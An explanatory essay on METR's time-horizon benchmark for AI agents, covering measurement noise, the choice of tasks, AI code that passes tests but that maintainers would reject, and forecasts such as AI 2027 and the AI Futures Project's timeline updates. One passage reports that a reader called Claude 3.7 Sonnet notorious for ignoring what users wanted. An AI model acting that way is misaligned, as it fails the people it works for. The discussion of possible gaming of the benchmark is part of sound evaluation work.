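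This dispute hardly affects the 50% horizon or its doubling time, but it makes any claim about highly reliable AI speculative. Kwa accepts this in a statement for METR. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero.

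### The choice of tasks

The time a task takes humans predicts AI success well across METR's whole suite, but much less well within parts of it. The RE-Bench problems are all eight hours long, so length can't explain why a model solves one and not another. HCAST supplies most of the tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, where the relationship is flat. Much of the overall relationship comes from comparing SWAA's steps of a few seconds with programming jobs that take hours. Kwa acknowledges that the error bars become very wide without SWAA, and that SWAA is lower in quality than some other easy benchmarks. But Kwa argues that the slope changes little whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds.

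According to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, only 14 tasks covered the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 fell. The topics of these tasks are public, so a developer could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. METR compared public and private tasks and found little difference for most models, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because a company can train on a topic without seeing the task. One reply to the post accepted that individual measurements are noisy and easy to game, but argued that six years of data and similar trends elsewhere still support exponential progress.

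METR had looked for such trends in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), which applied a version of the method to other benchmarks, including ones for self-driving and for operating a computer through its screen. METR warned that the data were often poorer than in the original study and that any single result was noisy, but found a similar trend overall. WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, gives a doubling time of about five months.

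Horizons differ widely between domains. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, partly because models perceive screens poorly. A factor of 40 to 100 is five to seven doublings, so even at the same rate of growth, visual computer use would be three or four years behind software. Kwa puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

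In some fields the measure may not work at all. Nguyen and Fithian recount that METR found little correlation in video understanding between how long a task takes humans and whether AI succeeds at it. Mertens and colleagues later found that human time predicted success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work involved. Kwa says the result remains unexplained. It is awkward for METR because its method should apply best to software work.

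Nathan Witkin, who criticised METR's work in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* in January 2026, does not accept other benchmarks as independent support for METR's findings. In a comment published by Transformer, Witkin says that many of them also use unrealistic tasks and guesses of how long humans take, and that the leading AI companies train their models heavily on all of them. Agreement between several benchmarks is weak evidence if they share the same errors.

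This is a strong objection to using the comparison as evidence about real work. All the benchmarks could show rapid progress because developers concentrate on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. The objection is weaker against the claim that models are improving quickly at such tasks, because guessed times distort the trend only if their errors vary with task length.

### Passing tests and doing the job

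Automatic scoring may favour AI models, because AI developers train them on problems that can be scored automatically. In its *Research Update* (2025), METR tested whether such scoring overstates what an agent can do. It gave 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each task, averaging 1.3 hours.

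The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's formula gives a similar rate, 43%, for a model with a one-hour horizon and β = 1 on tasks that take 1.3 hours. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand, and none was ready to use. All had at least three of five kinds of problem, such as missing documentation, poor formatting or too few tests. Even the four that had passed the tests would have taken a person an estimated 26 minutes to fix on average, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

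METR thought this could help explain an apparent contradiction in its results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, yet AI tools had slowed experienced developers down in a METR trial that included many hour-long tasks. But the sample was very small, and both projects have unusually strict standards. One reader of the *METR Research Update* on LessWrong asked for a replication with another model because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was notorious for ignoring what users wanted.

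In March 2026, METR followed with a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed code changes) by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%.

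Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Averaged across the models, the maintainers' scores were 24 percentage points lower than the automatic ones. Many rejections concerned code quality, but in some cases the code didn't solve the problem or broke something else.

If the 24-point gap held at every task length, a model would need to pass 74% of the automatic tests for maintainers to accept half its work. By METR's formula, a model with β = 1 would reach that point at about a third of its published horizon, or one and a half doublings lower. A constant gap would not change the doubling time. METR found some sign that the gap was widening, as the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic ones. But the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level, and it shrank to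 4.1 points, with a very large margin of error, when METR included only the best models of their time.

METR doesn't see the rejections as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. METR expects that better prompting could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and stronger ones might do better.

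In its November 2026 update, METR responded to this criticism by adding tasks that people have to judge. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed the change but said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

### What Kwa concedes and still defends

In a January 2026 statement for METR, Kwa conceded many of the critics' points about individual models' horizons. METR had estimated Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Kwa had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. A difference of 10 or 20% between two models means little. The tasks may also be unrepresentative, because METR mostly builds ones that models can't yet do but might manage within a year or two. Developers can also turn any automatically scored task into training material. To avoid overstating real-world performance, METR would therefore have to make its tasks more realistic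 than the developers' own training, which Kwa considered hard.

Kwa also warns against using the horizon to decide what work to hand over to AI, because some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automation. An agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take a person longer to fix. Horizons of months or years are even harder to interpret, because most projects of that length involve working with other people, and METR's suite had no tasks in which an agent interacts with a person.

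Kwa still defends a long-run doubling time of six to seven months and the extrapolation to a one-month horizon around 2030. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis later supported Kwa's confidence that errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time. The 2030 date has less support, because horizons were already growing faster than the long-run rate when Kwa wrote.

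## How forecasters used the trend, 2025 to 2026

People who cite METR's chart often want to predict when AI will be able to take over a large body of work, such as programming or AI research. They choose a time horizon long enough for that work, assume a growth rate, and count the doublings needed to reach it. Some then add time for the gap between benchmark tasks and real jobs.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of roughly five hours, and a working month of 167 hours is about 33 times as long. Reaching a month from there takes five doublings, or about three years at seven months each and a year and a half at 3.6 months, the doubling time reported in November 2026. If horizons on real work are a tenth as long as on the benchmark, reaching a month takes another 3.3 doublings, which add almost two years at the slower pace or one year at the faster.

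Forecasters usually have the least evidence for their choice of a sufficient horizon. The essay *Where's my ten minute AGI* points out that most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people still write them long after AI reached a one-hour horizon. Its main explanation is that METR's horizons come from a narrow range of tasks and may not carry over to other work. This matters less for a forecast about programming than for one about all office jobs.

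### AI 2027 and growth that speeds up

The best-known forecast to use the trend is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI companies fully automate coding and then build superintelligence, both in 2027. The scenario assumed that METR's trend would keep speeding up, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

This assumption has a large effect, but only after several doublings. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. Five doublings then take about 16 months, compared with 20 at a constant rate, a difference that noisy measurements could easily hide. But even infinitely many doublings would take only 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would be infinite by then. At a constant rate, it would have doubled ten times.

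An AI that could do everything people can do, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon. Ordinary exponential growth never reaches infinity, so it must eventually be too slow to describe progress toward such an AI. This argument doesn't establish when the speed-up would happen, and the speed-up may reflect how METR defines the horizon more than any sudden gain in skill.

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a critique of the model, arguing that the authors had too little evidence for the accelerating curve and that the curve reached its end point at nearly the same date even when the starting horizon was absurdly short. The blogger also found that a graph the authors had shared did not match their model. The authors accepted that the graph was wrong but still considered faster-than-exponential growth plausible.

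Because of the error in the graph, the forecast looks less accurate when judged against the graph than against the model. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the projected 80% horizons with METR's measurements. Measured horizons were growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the April 2025 model in which events unfold as fast as in the scenario, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph. Readers who relied on the graph therefore expected much faster progress than the model implied.

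Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that real progress across all the scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised the estimate to about 75%. The horizon result is better than that average, but it covers less than a year, which is too short to test whether the doubling time is shrinking.

### Forecasts for 2026

After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt expected no sudden jump and put the doubling time at about 135 days. At that rate, GPT-5's 3.6-hour time horizon on the enlarged suite would have grown to about nine hours by the release of Claude Opus 4.6. METR measured 12 hours for that model. Greenblatt's forecast was good, given the width of METR's intervals.

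On 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast how long it would be at the end of the year. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra raised the median to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster, and put the 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

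By 5 March Cotra considered this much too low. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take a human more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of those reliably. Agents had also written a browser and a C compiler, very precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. Reaching 100 hours from 12 hours in February would require three doublings in eleven months, or one about every 107 days.

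In November, METR reported a time horizon of a working week. If that means roughly 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below the March guess. The comparison is rough because the new tasks differ from those Cotra had in mind.

Cotra also doubted that the measure would stay meaningful at such lengths. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on the result of the last. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and a project that takes years of labour nearly always consists of smaller pieces. If this pattern holds for projects of any size, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on all of them, with some agents managing and others carrying out the parts.

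Cotra thinks dividing a project into separate pieces probably won't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. Dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might itself take two months. A METR colleague has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team, rather than one person, would need.

The answer changes which time horizon a forecaster should use as a target. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 4.6 doublings beyond 80 hours, so at 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach the longer horizon almost a year and a half after the shorter one.

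Another forecast from early 2026 assumed the fast growth would end. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post, estimated from the TH1.1 results that horizons were doubling about every 3.5 months, or growing tenfold a year. The author checked this against the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. Progress on the ECI had also roughly doubled in speed in early 2024.

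The post attributes the faster growth largely to reinforcement learning. A company could expand this training very quickly as long as it used only a small share of the company's computing power, but once that share became sizable, the training could grow only about as fast as total computing power. The author therefore expected growth to slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Even then, two years of 3.5-month doublings would have made horizons about ten times longer than under the old trend. The author's median forecast for artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) was still only three years away.

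Several commenters thought the slowdown had already begun at the 80% level. They saw 80% horizons growing quickly up to o3 and then returning to their earlier slope, with Opus 4.6 roughly on that line. One thought this suggested that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons. METR's finding about strong models' failures on easy tasks somewhat supports that suspicion. The doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown at the 50% level, though the post allowed for one as late as 2027.

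### The AI Futures Project moves away from horizons

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times since *AI 2027*. One milestone it forecasts is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table gives the dates by which two of the project's forecasters thought there was a 50% chance of reaching this milestone.

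| Forecast made | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came largely from METR's data. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because he found Opus 4.6 so impressive.

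If the doubling time stays constant, Kokotajlo's faster rate brings the date forward about three times as much as the easier target does. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 was a little over an hour, about 12.4 doublings short of three working years. Those doublings take 68 months at the old rate and about 50 at the new one, a difference of about 18 months. Lowering the target to one year removes 1.6 doublings, or about six more months.

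Even with both changes, the calculation gives late 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. Most of the difference probably comes from the group's expectation that growth will speed up, especially as AI automates more of the research.

By August the group had found "huge weaknesses" in its use of time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially horizons will grow, and their answers lead to very different dates.

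The group now prefers to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. On those estimates, the amount above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

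This target is easier to justify than a one-year horizon, but the starting point is harder to measure. An Anthropic staff survey in April gave an average uplift of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low. The group also extrapolated AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates. The forecasts are still very uncertain, with Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder running from June 2027 to October 2070.

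The latest revision, on 10 November, was prompted mainly by new evidence about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. METR based the estimate on Anthropic's own version of the ECI and other internal evidence, not on time horizons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

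In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its previous rate. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow development, the forecasters all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, at which point a company would prefer a staff of AI researchers to the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

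These dates depend heavily on the estimated speed-up, which is uncertain. METR's estimate is 2, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One of the group's own simple extrapolations, based on what staff report about their productivity, gives mid-2028.

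### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam used figures from inside AI companies to argue that such forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He converted models' ECI scores into METR-style horizons and compared them with the horizons OpenAI and Google had found for their internal work. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons projected in *AI 2027* were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

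A second comparison uses the strongest models available on 1 September. The ECI conversion gives them a horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam puts this at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

That same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Despite the apparent conflict, this may be consistent with the twelve-minute figure, because an agent could complete some days-long tasks with guidance and still fail more than one in five short tasks without it.

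OpenAI's November report on the same subject gives success rates for agents working without human intervention. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

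METR's formula can convert these rates into approximate horizons, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the middle of the two bands. For October, it gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratio. Naam's number is therefore consistent with OpenAI's success rates, although the 80% figure is a long extrapolation from tasks of at least two hours.

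Naam responds to the objections that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. Anthropic's lead could explain part of the ratios of 133 and 177, which use the strongest models from any company, but it can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, for which Naam matched the models.

The objection to the ECI is stronger. The index has no units of human time, and METR's old suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the converted 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is an extrapolation. METR's 80% horizons have been about five to ten times shorter than its 50% horizons, so the week-long 50% horizon of November would imply an 80% horizon of roughly four to eight hours. That is 20 to 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is a very large gap but much smaller than the 133-fold gap given by the converted figure.

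Impossible tasks can shorten a model's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of five hours and an 80% horizon of 75 minutes (β = 1 in METR's formula), and 15% of its tasks at every length are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it must succeed on 94% of the possible ones, which cuts its 80% horizon to 19 minutes. Its 50% horizon falls to 3.5 hours. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. Failures on tasks that a person could finish by asking a colleague should count, because they reflect a real obstacle to automation, but failures on tasks that nobody could complete reveal nothing about AI.

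METR and OpenAI may also measure human time differently. METR's times are for newcomers to a project, who took five to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers in a small METR test. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own experienced researchers, this difference alone could account for much of the 33-fold gap.

A constant 33-fold gap, or about five doublings, would delay any given horizon by only a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam's claim that the gap is widening is therefore more damaging to the forecasts. According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

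The success rates reported by EconoTimes fit that claim at 80% but much less well at 50%. By METR's formula, the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, a doubling time of about five months, while the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so these figures don't isolate improvements in the models. If researchers assign harder work as the agents get better, the figures understate the improvement.

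Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), also suggests that automation is still partial. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, and reported that people remain involved even where AI is automating parts of the work. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic applies only to well-specified tasks. Anthropic has not published internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, and Naam has called on it to do so.
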